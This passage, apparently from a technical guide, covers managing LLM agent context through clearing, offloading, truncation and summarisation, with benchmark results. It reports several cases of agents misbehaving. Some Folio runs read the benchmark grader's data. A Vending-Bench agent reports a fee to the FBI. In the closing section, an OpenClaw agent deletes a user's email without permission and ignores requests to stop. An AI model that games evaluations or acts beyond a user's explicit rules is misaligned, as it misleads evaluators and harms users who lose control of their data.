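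That figure depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but would have needed 111 days to fill its context. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. But a high correlation wouldn't show that full contexts cause breakdowns either, because an agent that gets through more simulated days per message will both fill its context and stop selling on later days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had stopped growing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context was full. Breakdowns typically began with a misreading. An agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the vending machine and got an error. It then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the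 daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

The benchmark doesn't show how agents perform at 100,000 tokens, since no context grew that large, but it does contain some evidence that longer contexts hurt performance. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, all well below the model's maximum, and the agents with higher limits did worse. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting and the results varied widely.

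### Testing which problem an agent has

The number of tokens in an agent's context is a poor guide to how well it will work. GLM-5.3 answered most questions correctly with a whole book in its context, while agents in *Vending-Bench* broke down with 30,000 tokens or fewer. A builder whose agent gets worse over a run therefore needs to find out what in the context is causing the decline.

Restarting the failed catalogue run at round 8, with and without the irrelevant product sheets, would show whether the sheets did any harm, but not whether the harm came from their length or their content. Two more versions of the history can help answer that.

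| History at round 8 | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | How often the agent makes the mistake |
| Without the irrelevant product sheets | Length and similar content together |
| With those sheets replaced by unrelated text of the same length | Similar content alone |
| Without the failed calls in rounds 1, 3 and 4 | The agent's earlier mistakes |

If replacing the sheets helps as much as removing them, the similar products were confusing the agent, and `filter` should return fewer of them or include their stock levels. If only removing them helps, the context is too long for this model. If removing the failed calls helps, the harness could move them out of the context and keep a one-line note that "weight" isn't a valid field.

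With twenty restarts of each version, a difference of fewer than about six failures could easily be due to chance. If all four versions fail equally often, the model is overlooking the stock level for some other reason, and shortening its context won't help.

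## Keeping tool results out of the context and clearing old ones

If old product sheets make the catalogue agent miss the stock level, the simplest remedy is to have `filter` return fewer of them. The model doesn't have to reread text that never enters the context. Removing text later is harder, because the harness has to predict what the agent will still need, and any change to old text invalidates part of the cache.

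### Returning less

Web-search agents show how much the size of a tool result matters. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, looked at how earlier agents ended their runs on 300 BrowseComp questions:

- A ReAct agent received the text of ten web pages from every search. It mostly filled its context window, and the harness then made it answer without tools.
- Search-o1 fetched ten pages per search too, but a model condensed them before they entered the agent's context. Its failures came almost entirely from running out of calls.
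- Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, in which a manager agent delegates the searching, often stopped too early. In 10 percent of runs it used no tools at all.

Yen and colleagues then built an agent called SLIM, which has two small tools instead of one large one. Its `search` tool returns ten results, each with only a title, address and short snippet. If one looks promising, the agent passes its address and a query to `browse`, which returns the page's best-matching passage. Every 50 rounds, the model summarizes the whole run and the summary replaces the history.

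The table shows BrowseComp results with OpenAI's o3. Every search and every page fetched counts as a call, so a single search by Search-o1 can count as eleven.

| | Limit on rounds | Correct | Calls per question | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | | 17.0% | 0 | $0.08 |
| ReAct | 10 | 7.0% | 23 | $0.18 |
| Search-o1 | 50 | 48.3% | 306 | $1.43 |
| Search-o1 | 100 | 55.7% | 457 | $2.47 |
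| SLIM | 50 | 44.7% | 37 | $0.56 |
| SLIM | 150 | 56.0% | 76 | $1.25 |

SLIM's main advantage is its price, since Search-o1 reached almost the same score but cost twice as much. When the researchers repeated the closest comparison three times, SLIM averaged 53.0 percent with 51 calls and Search-o1 averaged 49.3 percent with 299. SLIM used slightly more uncached tokens, so its savings came from fetching fewer pages.

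These results are hard to credit to any one part of SLIM. With a limit of 50 rounds, the agent never reaches its first summary, so its score of 44.7 percent comes from the two tools alone. The score was 11 points higher with a limit of 150 rounds. The summaries may have made the longer limit possible, but no test gave the agent 150 rounds with its full history.

The tests of single components are also inconclusive. Removing `browse` lowered the score of a smaller model, o4-mini, from 40.7 to 34.3 percent, but SLIM's own score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across three runs. Returning less text didn't reliably help the ReAct agent. It scored 7.0 percent with ten pages per search, 9.7 percent with five, and 5.0 percent with ten shorter pages.

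An agent may still use smaller tool results poorly. In about 70 percent of SLIM's failed runs, the correct answer had appeared in a tool result.

The catalogue could use the same division. Its `search` tool returns about 300 tokens per jacket, or 12,000 for forty. If it returned only a line with each jacket's name, price, weight and stock level, that might take 30 tokens per jacket, or 1,200 for forty. A second tool could return the full description of any jacket the agent selects.

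### Loading fewer tool definitions

Tool definitions also use tokens in every round. An agent with 100 tools at 200 tokens each processes 20,000 tokens of definitions per round, or a million over fifty rounds.

Lumer, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MemTool*, had agents load tools as needed from a collection of 5,000 MCP servers while they handled 100 user requests in a row. They compared three arrangements:

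- The agent searches for tools and removes old ones itself. If it exceeds 128 tools, it gets an error telling it to remove some.
- Before each request, separate model calls remove old tools and find new ones. The agent then has to work with that set.
- A separate call removes old tools, but the agent can search for new ones as it works.

When agents managed their own tools, reasoning models removed 90 to 94 percent of the tools they had added, while medium-sized models removed 0 to 60 percent. A separate removal step worked consistently across models. Agents that could search for tools while working completed the most tasks, because they could search again if the first search missed something. The third arrangement therefore seems the safest choice for a weaker model.

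Changing tools in the middle of a run can cost more than it saves. Tool definitions usually come before the history, so changing them makes the provider process the whole history again. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, keeping 20,000 tokens of definitions in the cache for fifty rounds costs about 30 cents, while processing the catalogue agent's 101,000 tokens again at round 50 costs about 50 cents. It's better to choose the tools when a task begins and keep them until it ends.

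### Processing large results in code

Some questions require a lot of data but have a short answer. The agent can write a program that calls the tools, works through their results and returns only what the agent needs. With the catalogue's original two tools, such a program might look like this:

```python
jackets = search("waterproof jacket", 90)
in_stock = {p["name"] for p in jackets if p["stock"] > 0}

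for p in filter("weight_g", "<", 500):
    if p["name"] in in_stock:
        print(p["name"], p["weight_g"])
```

The search returns about 27,000 tokens, but none of them enter the context. The agent receives a short list that includes the Skua but not the Tern. The program also combines the stock levels with the weights, which the agent failed to do in its original run.

Zeng and colleagues tested this approach on LOCA-bench with environments of 128,000 tokens. They also tested clearing, which replaces old tool results with short placeholders. Each table cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average number of tokens per run, including text that the harness later removed.

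| | Neither | Clearing | Processing in code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7%, 191K | 12.0%, 206K | 24.0%, 103K |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3%, 101K | 24.0%, 187K | 30.7%, 76K |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7%, 141K | 40.0%, 181K | 49.3%, 102K |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0%, 433K | not tested | 40.0%, 382K |

Processing results in code was the only method that helped every model and shortened every run. It keeps data out of the context, and a program can go through every page of a long list without stopping early. Implementation details matter, because Claude solved 49.3 percent of the tasks with Anthropic's own version of the feature.

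The agent needs information about the data's structure before it can write the program. It also misses anything the program doesn't print, such as a safety recall in a product description. The harness runs code written by a model, so it needs a sandbox that limits what the code can access.

### Dropping the oldest rounds

Truncation drops the oldest rounds once the context reaches a limit. It is easy to program and keeps the context within the limit. But the agent loses the calls along with their results, so it may repeat those calls.

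Truncation also works badly with prompt caching. Each time the harness drops a round, all the later text moves forward, and the provider can reuse only the cached instructions at the top. This happens less often if the harness drops many rounds at once and then lets the context grow again.

### Clearing old results

Clearing removes an old result but leaves the call in place, so the agent can still see what it has tried. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that runs on the company's servers, with these main settings:

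- The trigger is the size at which clearing starts, by default 100,000 tokens.
- The harness keeps the most recent results, by default three.
- A builder can set a minimum number of tokens to clear, so that the harness doesn't disturb the cache for a small saving.
- A builder can exempt particular tools.

The developer's copy of the history stays complete. If the agent has a tool for saving notes, it gets a warning before clearing starts, so it can write down what it needs.

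Suppose the catalogue agent keeps only its last three results from the start of the run. Over fifty rounds, the model reads the initial 3,000 tokens 50 times. It reads 200-token calls $0 + 1 + \dots + 49 = 1{,}225$ times, and 1,800-token results $0 + 1 + 2 + 47 \times 3 = 144$ times. The total is

$$50 \times 3{,}000 + 1{,}225 \times 200 + 144 \times 1{,}800 = 654{,}200$$

tokens, compared with 2.6 million for the full history. Placeholders of 20 tokens each bring it to about 676,000.

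Caching changes the saving considerably. From round 5 on, the harness clears one more result every round, so the provider has to reprocess about 6,000 tokens each time. The next table compares this with clearing in batches, where the harness waits until the context passes 30,000 tokens and then clears all but the last three results. The table assumes that the provider can reuse everything before the first change and that the harness writes the rest to the cache.

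| | Tokens read | Context at round 50 | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 2,600,000 | 101,000 | $10.40 | $1.00 |
| Drop the oldest rounds to stay under 20,000 tokens | 878,000 | 19,000 | $3.51 | $3.42 |
| Clear one result every round | 676,000 | 19,100 | $2.70 | $1.51 |
| Clear in batches | 1,007,000 | 20,900 | $4.03 | $0.83 |

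With caching, clearing every round costs 50% more than clearing nothing, even though the model reads about a quarter as many tokens. Clearing in batches costs the least because it changes old text only five times. The harness could save a little by not caching text it is about to change, but the cost ranking of the four methods would stay the same.

The default trigger of 100,000 tokens wouldn't help here, because the catalogue agent first passes it at the start of round 50, when hardly any work is left.

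*ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how clearing old tool results affects caching in coding agents. In one run, the share of input read from the cache fell from 84 to 23 percent when the harness cleared results as they passed a certain age. The lost caching added an average of 5.1 cents per task, almost a third of the total cost.

Clearing can also remove useful results. In the failed catalogue run, keeping the last three results at round 8 would have left only product sheets and removed the stock levels from round 2. It would also have removed the empty list from round 3, even though a placeholder takes up about as much space. A harness should keep short results and error messages, because they take up little space and save the agent from repeating a mistake.

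### Does clearing improve the agent's work?

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29 percent on an internal set of search tasks, and by 39 percent when the agent could also save notes. In a web-search test of 100 rounds, clearing cut token use by 84 percent, and agents without it could run out of context before they could answer. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, published without the underlying scores.

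The gains in LOCA-bench were much smaller. With old tool results cleared, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 each completed one more task out of 75, and Gemini 3 Flash completed two more. Those differences could easily be due to chance.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared clearing old tool results with model-written summaries, using the coding agent SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Tool results suit clearing well here because they made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average round in an earlier test. The clearing version kept the last ten tool results. The summarizing version summarized 21 rounds at a time and kept the last ten rounds in full.

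| | Full history | Clearing | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

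Both methods usually cut the cost by about half, and in most rows the success rates are too close to tell apart. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which did significantly worse with clearing than with its full history, and worse still with summaries.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 rounds with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7 percent of the total cost.

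The right number of results to keep depends on the harness. When the researchers moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands, keeping ten results made the agent much worse, and they had to keep 58 for it to do as well as it did with summaries. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes attempts that failed because of syntax errors. So the last ten results in OpenHands may contain much less useful information.

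Clearing isn't always cheaper than summarizing. In tests by Su and colleagues, clearing cost roughly 16 cents per task, compared with 11.4 cents for summarizing, because it lost the savings from caching. Their agents had a budget of only 16,000 tokens, so old text changed often.

Even if the harness clears every old result, the context keeps growing, because the calls and the agent's reasoning stay in it. In the catalogue run, each round still adds 220 tokens. Under the tight budget used by Su and colleagues, instructions, commands and reasoning took up about two-thirds of the space. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore tried clearing results first and summarizing only after a longer stretch. On 50 tasks, this cost 7 percent less than clearing alone and 11 percent less than summarizing alone.

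### Storing results with a way back

A cleared result is lost unless the agent can fetch it again. Su and colleagues found that four common ways of shortening the context, including clearing and summarizing, left the agent unable to recover 17 to 48 percent of the text its tools had returned. Offloading avoids this by storing the full result outside the context and leaving a reference in its place.

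ReFold, the system Su and colleagues built for coding agents, works like this:

1. The harness keeps the complete history and builds a shorter context from it.
2. If a result repeats text that the agent has already seen, such as part of a file, the harness replaces the second copy with a pointer to the first.
3. With every call, the agent writes one line about what it is doing and lists any of the last three rounds whose results it no longer needs. The harness replaces each listed round with its one-line description, plus a few details such as function names.
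4. The harness makes these changes only once every three rounds, so the cache survives in between.
5. If the agent wants something back, it calls `restore` with the round number. The harness adds the original text at the end of the context, which leaves the cached part unchanged.

ReFold needs no extra model calls because the agent writes its notes as part of its normal output. Su and colleagues tested two Qwen3.6 models on five sets of 50 coding and command-line tasks. Compared with keeping the full history, ReFold used 18 to 60 percent fewer tokens and cost 2 to 45 percent less. The change in tasks solved ranged from one fewer to three more out of 50.

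In one replayed run, the waiting in step 4 raised the share of input that came from the cache from 51 to 87 percent. The evidence for `restore` is weaker. The researchers used recorded runs to show that the agent could get everything back with it, but didn't test whether agents solve fewer tasks without it.

Folio, the system Ruan and colleagues tested on LOCA-bench, lets the agent search and process stored results as well as restore them. In Folio, a turn is a user request together with all the work the agent does on it.

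1. The harness saves every result in full and gives each call a label. For example, `t3.12` is the twelfth call of the third turn. It also writes a line with the tool, the size of the result and, for large results, its structure. At the end of a turn, the model adds a short note on the outcome.
2. When the context gets too expensive, the harness rebuilds it from these lines and notes. Older turns get less detail, and the newest results stay in full.
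3. The agent can use a label to read part of a stored result, search it or run a program on it. It can also save findings that will survive the next rebuild.

In one run, the agent had to collect exam dates from 793 kilobytes of course announcements that were no longer in its context. It ran a program over the stored calls and got back 6,400 tokens.

Folio decides when to shorten the context by comparing two costs: rereading the extra text and writing a shorter version. Let $h_t$ be the number of cached tokens the model reads in request $t$, and let $S_t$ be the size the context would have after a rebuild. The harness keeps a running total of the excess:

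$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \max(0,\, h_t - S_t)$$

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model in these tests, new text costs 30 times as much as cached text. The harness therefore rebuilds the context when $E_t$ reaches 30 times the number of tokens it would have to rewrite. If it would have to rewrite 50,000 tokens, the threshold is 1.5 million. An agent whose context is 150,000 tokens above the target size reaches that threshold after ten requests.

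Folio solved 66 of the 75 tasks, compared with 54 for the same harness with summaries. Of the 16 tasks that only one of them solved, Folio solved 14, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The summarizing version also cost 2.4 times as much. Rebuilding the context took a median of 0.6 seconds, while writing a summary took 101 seconds. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents running on the same model, solved 59 and 57 tasks, which isn't significantly fewer than Folio.

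The comparison with summaries is somewhat unfair. The summarizing version did not summarize until its context reached about 908,000 tokens, while Folio typically rebuilt at 242,000, so part of Folio's advantage may come from acting earlier. Eight Folio runs and 11 summarizing runs also read data belonging to the benchmark's grader, and the researchers left those runs in the results.

It isn't clear how much the tools for reading and processing stored results help. On one set of 15 tasks, removing them cut the number solved from 13 to 8, but three of the seven failures were timeouts or technical errors. Removing the list of past calls as well raised the number solved to 11, but this setup cost 63 percent more than the full system.

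Keeping too little in the context is also expensive. When Ruan and colleagues cut the space for old and recent results from 70,000 tokens to 10,000, the number of rebuilds per set of 15 tasks rose from 13 to 49. The agent also went back to stored results 144 times instead of 12. The cheapest setting was 30,000 tokens.

### Choosing what to remove

The right method depends on whether the agent can fetch a result again, what resources that would take, and whether the result would be the same. Anthropic's guide *Context engineering* (He, 2026) recommends clearing data such as file contents, because the agent can call the tool again.

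Fetching a result again may cost more than keeping it. In the catalogue run, keeping a 1,800-token result in the cache costs about 0.036 cents per round. Fetching it again takes an extra round, which costs about 1.8 cents with a 20,000-token context, as much as keeping the result for 50 rounds. With 25 rounds left, clearing the result saves money only if the chance that the agent will need it again is below 50%. This estimate leaves out the cost of rewriting the cache, which favors keeping the result, and any harm the old text does to the agent's work, which favors clearing it.

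| Result | If the agent fetches it again | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A jacket's specification sheet | Cheap, and the same | Clear it |
| A stock level | Cheap, but it may have changed | Clear it, and check again before answering |
| A price already quoted to the customer | Cheap, but it may have changed | Store the original |
| A slow or paid database query | Expensive | Store it and leave a reference |
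| An order confirmation | The call would place a second order | Store it, and keep the order number in the context |

A stored copy of a tool result shows what was true when the agent made the call. When a customer needs the current stock level, a new call is better than even a perfect copy of the old result.

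## Summarising the history and checking what the summary loses

Clearing and offloading leave the agent's own calls and reasoning in the context, so a long enough run still fills it. Compaction shrinks that text too, by having a model replace old history with a summary. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the rule for the agent's next context as

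$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar{z}_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| \le B \\ C(\bar{z}_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{z}_{t+1}$ is the old context plus the latest call and result, $B$ is the budget in tokens, and $C$ is the model that writes the summary. Each summary becomes part of the text that $C$ summarizes next time. If one summary leaves out a fact, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent finds it again.

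Suppose the catalogue agent has a budget of 20,000 tokens and each summary takes up 1,000. The harness then compacts the history before rounds 10, 19, 28, 37 and 46, so a stock level from round 2 has to survive five summaries to reach round 50. If each summary keeps it with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that it survives is $0.9^5$, or about 59 percent. (The real chance may be higher, because a fact that one summary keeps is probably one that the next will keep too.)

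Over the fifty rounds, the model reads about 680,000 tokens, including what it reads to write the summaries. With caching, that costs about $0.75, compared with $1.00 for keeping everything. The saving is small, so the main reason to compact a run like this is to free up space in the context window.

### What a summary has to carry

Suppose the customer who wants the jacket also wrote, "Don't order anything until I say so," and the agent has a tool for placing orders. The harness compacts the history after round 7 of the failed run. A poor summary might look like this:

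```
The customer wants a light waterproof jacket. After some trouble
with the filter tool, several options turned up. The Tern is the
lightest at 430 grams. Next step: complete the purchase.
```

It reads well, but an agent that follows it will try to order a jacket that is out of stock, without permission. Here is a better one:

```
GOAL: Find a waterproof jacket that weighs under 500 grams and is
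  in stock.
RULES: "Don't order anything until I say so." (customer)
DONE: Searched for waterproof jackets and saw 40 (round 2).
  Filtered by weight and found 6 products under 500 g (round 6).
  No order placed.
FOUND: Tern, 430 g, OUT OF STOCK. Skua, 470 g, in stock.
  Other 4 products: not compared with the stock list.
FAILED: filter on "weight" returns nothing. The field is "weight_g".
OPEN: Check the Skua's stock again, then recommend it.
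STORED RESULTS: round 2 (stock levels), round 6 (weights).
```

This takes perhaps 200 tokens, while the history it replaces takes about 25,000. Each part prevents a particular mistake:

| Part of the summary | What the agent may do without it |
| --- | --- |
| The goal, with all its conditions | Recommend a jacket that is out of stock |
| Standing rules, in the user's own words | Place an order without permission |
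| Completed actions | Place the same order twice |
| Failed attempts | Filter by "weight" again |
| Open items | Stop early or start over |
| References to stored results | Rely on a doubtful detail because it can't check the original |

One line per failed attempt is usually enough, as in the DeLoop experiments.

Open-source agents use similar templates. OpenClaw's has sections for the goal, constraints, progress, decisions, next steps and critical context. Under the template in Hermes, another open-source agent, the model must also quote the user's latest unanswered request, including a request to stop or undo something. It must describe finished actions in the past tense so that the agent won't mistake them for instructions.

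### When the model doesn't write a summary

A model that has just made dozens of tool calls may respond to a request for a summary with another tool call. In JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction*, an engineer describes an agent that was fixing a software bug. After about 100 messages, the harness asked the model for the key facts so far. The model replied with a tool call, the harness stored that call as the summary, and the agent restarted the task from the beginning.

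Removing the list of tools didn't help, because the model then called tools that no longer existed. The engineer eventually put the whole history into a single message, with tags around each call and result, and asked the model to summarise it. This worked immediately, probably because the history no longer looked like a conversation for the model to continue.

The agent still explored the project from scratch after reading its summary. The engineer fixed this by presenting the summary as the agent's own message, in which the agent explained that it had been working on the task and had needed to compress its memory. The next message, from the user, was an instruction to continue.

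This is one engineer's account and includes no success rates, but it suggests a simple safeguard. The harness should check that the model has returned text with the expected sections before deleting any history.

### Do summaries beat dropping the oldest rounds?

Min and colleagues found that summarising the history often did no better than truncating it, even though a summary can keep something from every round. They tested MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and used the same model to write the summaries with OpenClaw's template. The truncating version always kept the instructions, the task and the latest round, and dropped the other rounds oldest first.

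With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries did better only at the tightest budget, where agents solved 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with truncation. Neither method did as well as keeping the full history.

Truncation has an advantage in AppWorld because the apps keep their data, so an agent that loses a result can call the tool again. The catalogue agent can likewise look up a jacket's weight again. But if a customer mentions a wool allergy in round 1 and truncation removes that remark, the agent can't recover it with a tool call.

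Compression also made the agent less consistent. Min and colleagues ran each task twice. As the budget shrank, the gap widened between the share of tasks the agent solved at least once and the share it solved both times. Compression did more harm on tasks that needed more steps, even with summaries.

Part of the problem was that agents with a summary often failed to detect that they had finished. For each run with at least one compaction, the researchers took the last decision and sampled ten possible next actions from each of three contexts.

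| Context at the last decision | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| Truncated to 2,000 tokens | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Summary, 2,000 tokens | 44.6% | 37.3% |

With a summary, the agent more often kept working, or supplied an answer when the task didn't call for one.

Summaries also weakened the influence of recent events. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from each version of the context and measured how far the choices differed from those made with the full history. Their measure starts from the total variation distance,

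$$D(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under the two contexts. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the agent would never choose the same action under both. The researchers then corrected it for sampling noise.

| What followed the previous summary | Distance from the full history |
| --- | --- |
| The new rounds in full | 0.149 |
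| Nothing, but an updated summary covered the new rounds | 0.233 |
| Nothing, and the new rounds were missing | 0.289 |

Summarizing the new rounds closed only about 40 percent of the gap between leaving them out and keeping them in full. The summaries may have omitted or distorted information, or stated it in a way the agent failed to use. The experiment can't separate these causes, but its result is a good reason to keep several recent rounds in full next to the summary.

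### Testing the agent before and after compaction

If a run fails after a compaction, the summary may not be to blame, because the agent might have failed anyway. Min and colleagues therefore compared what the agent did with and without each new summary, starting from the same point:

1. Save the state of the apps at the moment of compaction.
2. Let the agent continue for up to five actions with the context it had before the compaction.
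3. Restore the saved state and let the agent continue with the new summary instead.
4. Repeat both versions several times.
5. Count the actions that the apps rejected and the calls that the agent had already made, and compare the two versions.

They did this at 590 compactions, with 4,640 continuations in all. On the first action, the summary led to about 11 more rejected actions per 100 continuations. Repeated calls rose less at first, by about 3 per 100, but the increase grew on the second action. The agent may first have acted on a wrong idea of where it was in the task, then called tools again to find out.

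The test can miss errors in the summary. If the summary wrongly records the Tern as in stock, the agent can recommend it without making any rejected or repeated calls. The test also counts sensible repeats, such as checking a stock level again. The builder must be able to restore the environment, so they should run the test on a copy of the shop rather than with real orders.

### Using the test to improve the summaries

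TRACE, the method Min and colleagues propose, uses the paired test to rewrite the summary template without training any model. It gives a summary $s$ the score

$$Q(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{before}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{after}}(s)]$$

where $G$ is the number of rejected or repeated actions in a short continuation. If the agent averages 0.6 such actions with its old context and 1.4 with the summary, the summary scores $-0.8$.

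The researchers chose 12 compactions that covered different kinds of error. At each one, the model wrote three summaries with OpenClaw's template, and the researchers used the test to pick the best and the worst. A model was then given the 12 pairs and proposed five new templates. The researchers didn't show it what the agent did next, so it couldn't simply write a rule against each mistake. They kept the template that solved the most development tasks in both of two runs.

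The model also received the agent's instructions, because earlier attempts had produced templates that contradicted them. One template stated that variables from previous sessions were lost, although the agent could still use them.

The next table gives results on 168 other AppWorld tasks with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The template was optimized only with MiniMax-M3. "Both" is the share of tasks solved in each of two runs.

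| | MiniMax-M3, average | MiniMax-M3, both | Kimi-K2.7-Code, average | Kimi-K2.7-Code, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Truncation | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
| OpenClaw's template | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes's template | 65.2% | 49.4% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| TRACE | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

TRACE did best among the compressed versions with both models. With MiniMax-M3, it did much worse than the full history, especially on medium and hard tasks. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, it did slightly better than the full history, while the other two templates did worse than truncation. Hermes's template was weaker than OpenClaw's despite its extra fields, so more detail doesn't necessarily make a template better.

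The winning template instructs the model to apply a test to each fact: "will a later step read this and act differently?" It also contains many details about AppWorld, such as where to find the user's contacts and which call ends a task. Reminding the agent of that call probably helps with the failure to stop. Min and colleagues don't separate the effect of the paired test from that of showing the template writer the agent's instructions, so much of the gain may come from the instructions. A team using this method would need to optimize its own template.

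### Learning from runs that fail only when compressed

An earlier method judges a summary template by whether the agent finishes the task. In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on training tasks with and without compression and collected the tasks it solved only without compression. A model compared the two histories for each task, described what the compressed one had lost, and used that description to rewrite the template. An optional second step used successful compressed runs to identify information the agent hadn't used and drop it from later summaries.

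The table shows results on the same 168 AppWorld tasks, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and summarizer.

| | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Peak context in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 56.0% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 9,930 |
| Truncation | 45.8% | 84.2% | 39.6% | 15.9% | 6,730 |
| Plain request for a summary | 43.5% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 6,930 |
| ACON, first step | 51.2% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 7,170 |
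| ACON, both steps | 56.5% | 86.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 7,330 |

ACON matches the full history's overall score but scores 9.5 points lower on the hard tasks, which need compression most. Truncation again did slightly better than a plain summary. The method's rationale is the comparison between successful and failed runs, but this contributed little, as the first step's score fell by only 0.6 points when the template writer saw just the failed runs.

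Optimizing the template cost less than $2, on top of about $20 for the training runs. With a small model writing the summaries, the cost per task fell from 33.1 to 28.5 cents, but those figures exclude caching, which would make the full history cheaper. In a separate timing test, compression raised the median time per task from 73 to 88 seconds.

ACON's templates didn't transfer well to newer models. In tests by Min and colleagues, agents using them solved about 62 percent of tasks with MiniMax-M3 and 40 to 43 percent with Kimi-K2.7-Code, fewer than with OpenClaw's general template. One possible reason is that ACON's first template includes a reminder that memory resets and the agent must recreate its variables, which contradicts the agent's instructions in those tests that variables carried over.

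### Summaries in web research

Summaries have a clearer advantage over truncation in web research, where it can take many searches to find a fact again. In *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents searched until their context was nearly full. A separate model then summarised the evidence, the gaps and the next steps, and the agent restarted with only the question and that summary.

The next table shows results for WebSailor-30B, an open web-research agent with a 32,000-token window. Every version could make up to 60 tool calls.

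| What happened as the window filled | GAIA | BrowseComp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run ended | 45.0% | 12.8% |
| The harness dropped the oldest text | 40.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B wrote a summary | 45.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSumTool-30B wrote a summary | 47.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B wrote a summary | 51.5% | 18.8% |

The choice of summarizer greatly affected the results. Wu and colleagues trained ReSumTool-30B, a version of Qwen3-30B, on more than 9,000 summaries written by GPT-OSS-120B. Across three agents and three benchmarks, using summaries improved accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with ending the run. Training the agents to work from summaries added another 8.2 points.

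The summarizer also suggests what to do next, so a strong one does some of the agent's reasoning. Part of the gain may come from this rather than from memory, which could explain why GPT-OSS-120B's summaries raised the GAIA score of a much smaller agent, WebSailor-3B, from 25.6 to 40.5 percent.

Summarising helps less when the context window is larger. With a stronger agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, summaries raised the BrowseComp score from 27.7 to 34.5 percent with a 32,000-token window, but only from 42.2 to 44.5 percent with a 128,000-token window.

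### What commercial interfaces offer

As of late 2026, a builder can leave compaction to the model provider. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions, both in beta. In one, the application controls when to request a summary, and can keep recent turns word for word and have the summary written in the background while the agent continues. In the other, the provider compacts the history automatically at a set size. On Amazon's cloud service, that size must be at least 50,000 tokens, according to AWS's *Compaction*. Builders can write their own summary prompt, but it replaces the default one, so it has to cover everything the agent needs.

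OpenAI also offers automatic and on-demand compaction, but it encrypts the summaries, so people can't read them. A developer can check whether a rule or a stock level has survived only by watching what the agent does next, which makes a before-and-after test more useful. If a developer adds a tool in the middle of a conversation, automatic compaction keeps its definition, but after on-demand compaction the developer has to supply it again.

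Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can use a provider's compaction or its own. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the default threshold for compaction as 90 percent of the context window. If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect warns it to save important content before compaction.

### Rules that disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

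The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after several messages telling it to stop. Accounts of the damage also differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

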